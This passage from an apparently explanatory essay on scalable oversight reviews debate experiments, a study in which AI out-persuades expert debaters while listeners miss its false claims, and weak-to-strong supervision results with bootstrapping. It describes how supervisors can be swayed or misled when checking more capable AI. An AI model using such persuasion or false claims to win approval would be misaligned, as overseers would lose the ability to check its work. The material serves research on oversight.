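Experiments with longer debates had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and that of weaker models acting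 as judges from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

In all these experiments the judge lacked information that the debaters had. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also included tasks in which the judge had all the information but was a weaker model. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the results were mixed when debate was compared with judges answering alone. This matters for the analogy because a debater can supply missing information with a quotation, but a judge who can't follow the reasoning needs more than that.

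### One persuader and no opponent

A supervisor will often hear from only one side, as when a single AI system explains its own work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how persuasive AI is when people hear only its side. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

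Members of the public shifted people's ratings by 4.7 points on average. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, shifted them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. AI shifted them by about 12.9 points, so its lead over the elite debaters was larger than their lead over the public. None of the 275 people tested showed convincing signs of beating the AI average. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

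The cause seems to have been a difference in degree. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. In a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, and few people could check facts that fast.

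More worrying for supervision, the listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with how much listeners felt the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Slowing AI down removed its advantage over people, but it wouldn't by itself make listeners better at spotting errors.

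The study doesn't show that supervisors are helpless, because its listeners were taking part in a survey about policy, with no opponent to correct the persuader and no duty to check anything. The effects also faded among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a short-lived effect may still be enough to sway a supervisor who has to decide the same day whether to approve a piece of work.

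### When the gap widens

Cotra describes optimists who expect people to practise on milder versions of the problem and then scale up what works, and pessimists who expect few chances to practise the hardest parts. The optimists' approach depends on results changing predictably as the gap between supervisor and AI grows. Burns and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their models covered a ten-millionfold range of computing power.

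Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language questions but a smaller share on chess puzzles. Someone who had seen only the language results would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for chess. The share can fall even when the student's score doesn't. Suppose a supervisor scores 40 and its student scores 50. If the student's ceiling is 60, the PGR is 0.5. If a larger student also scores 50 but has a ceiling of 90, the PGR is only 0.2, because the supervisor has drawn out much less of what that student can do.

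The best method can also change with the size of the gap between supervisor and student. Rewarding confidence helped most when the gap was large, but did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students. People can only test methods on AI systems they can check, so they might reject a method they will later need, or keep one that will soon fail.

One way around this is bootstrapping, which avoids large gaps by having a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved the chess results, but it helped only a little on language questions and not at all with people's preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report gains from a similar chain once they filter each supervisor's answers. If people could reliably supervise an AI system slightly more capable than themselves, a chain might extend supervision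 to much more capable systems, though each step could pass on mistakes that nobody notices.

Small steps don't help if the supervisor lacks an ability entirely. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 600 right. If the 400 mistakes are random, a capable student can still find the pattern. If the supervisor can only guess, about 500 labels are right, but the labels contain no information about the answers. And if the 400 mistakes are systematic, such as those caused by a common misconception, the student may learn the misconception. Chess was close to the guessing case, since students learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors.

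The experiments are least informative about minds that work by different mechanisms. The GPT-4-family models that Burns and colleagues used shared a general design and training text, and differed mainly in size. That similarity may make a small model's mistakes easy for a large one to overcome. Human supervisors and AI systems would be much less alike, so their mistakes could cancel out more easily or be harder to detect. Experiments with human participants include some of that difference, but the systems those participants supervised could still do little that experts couldn't check. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares preparing for AI vastly more capable than people to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and says this "barely feels like an analogy".
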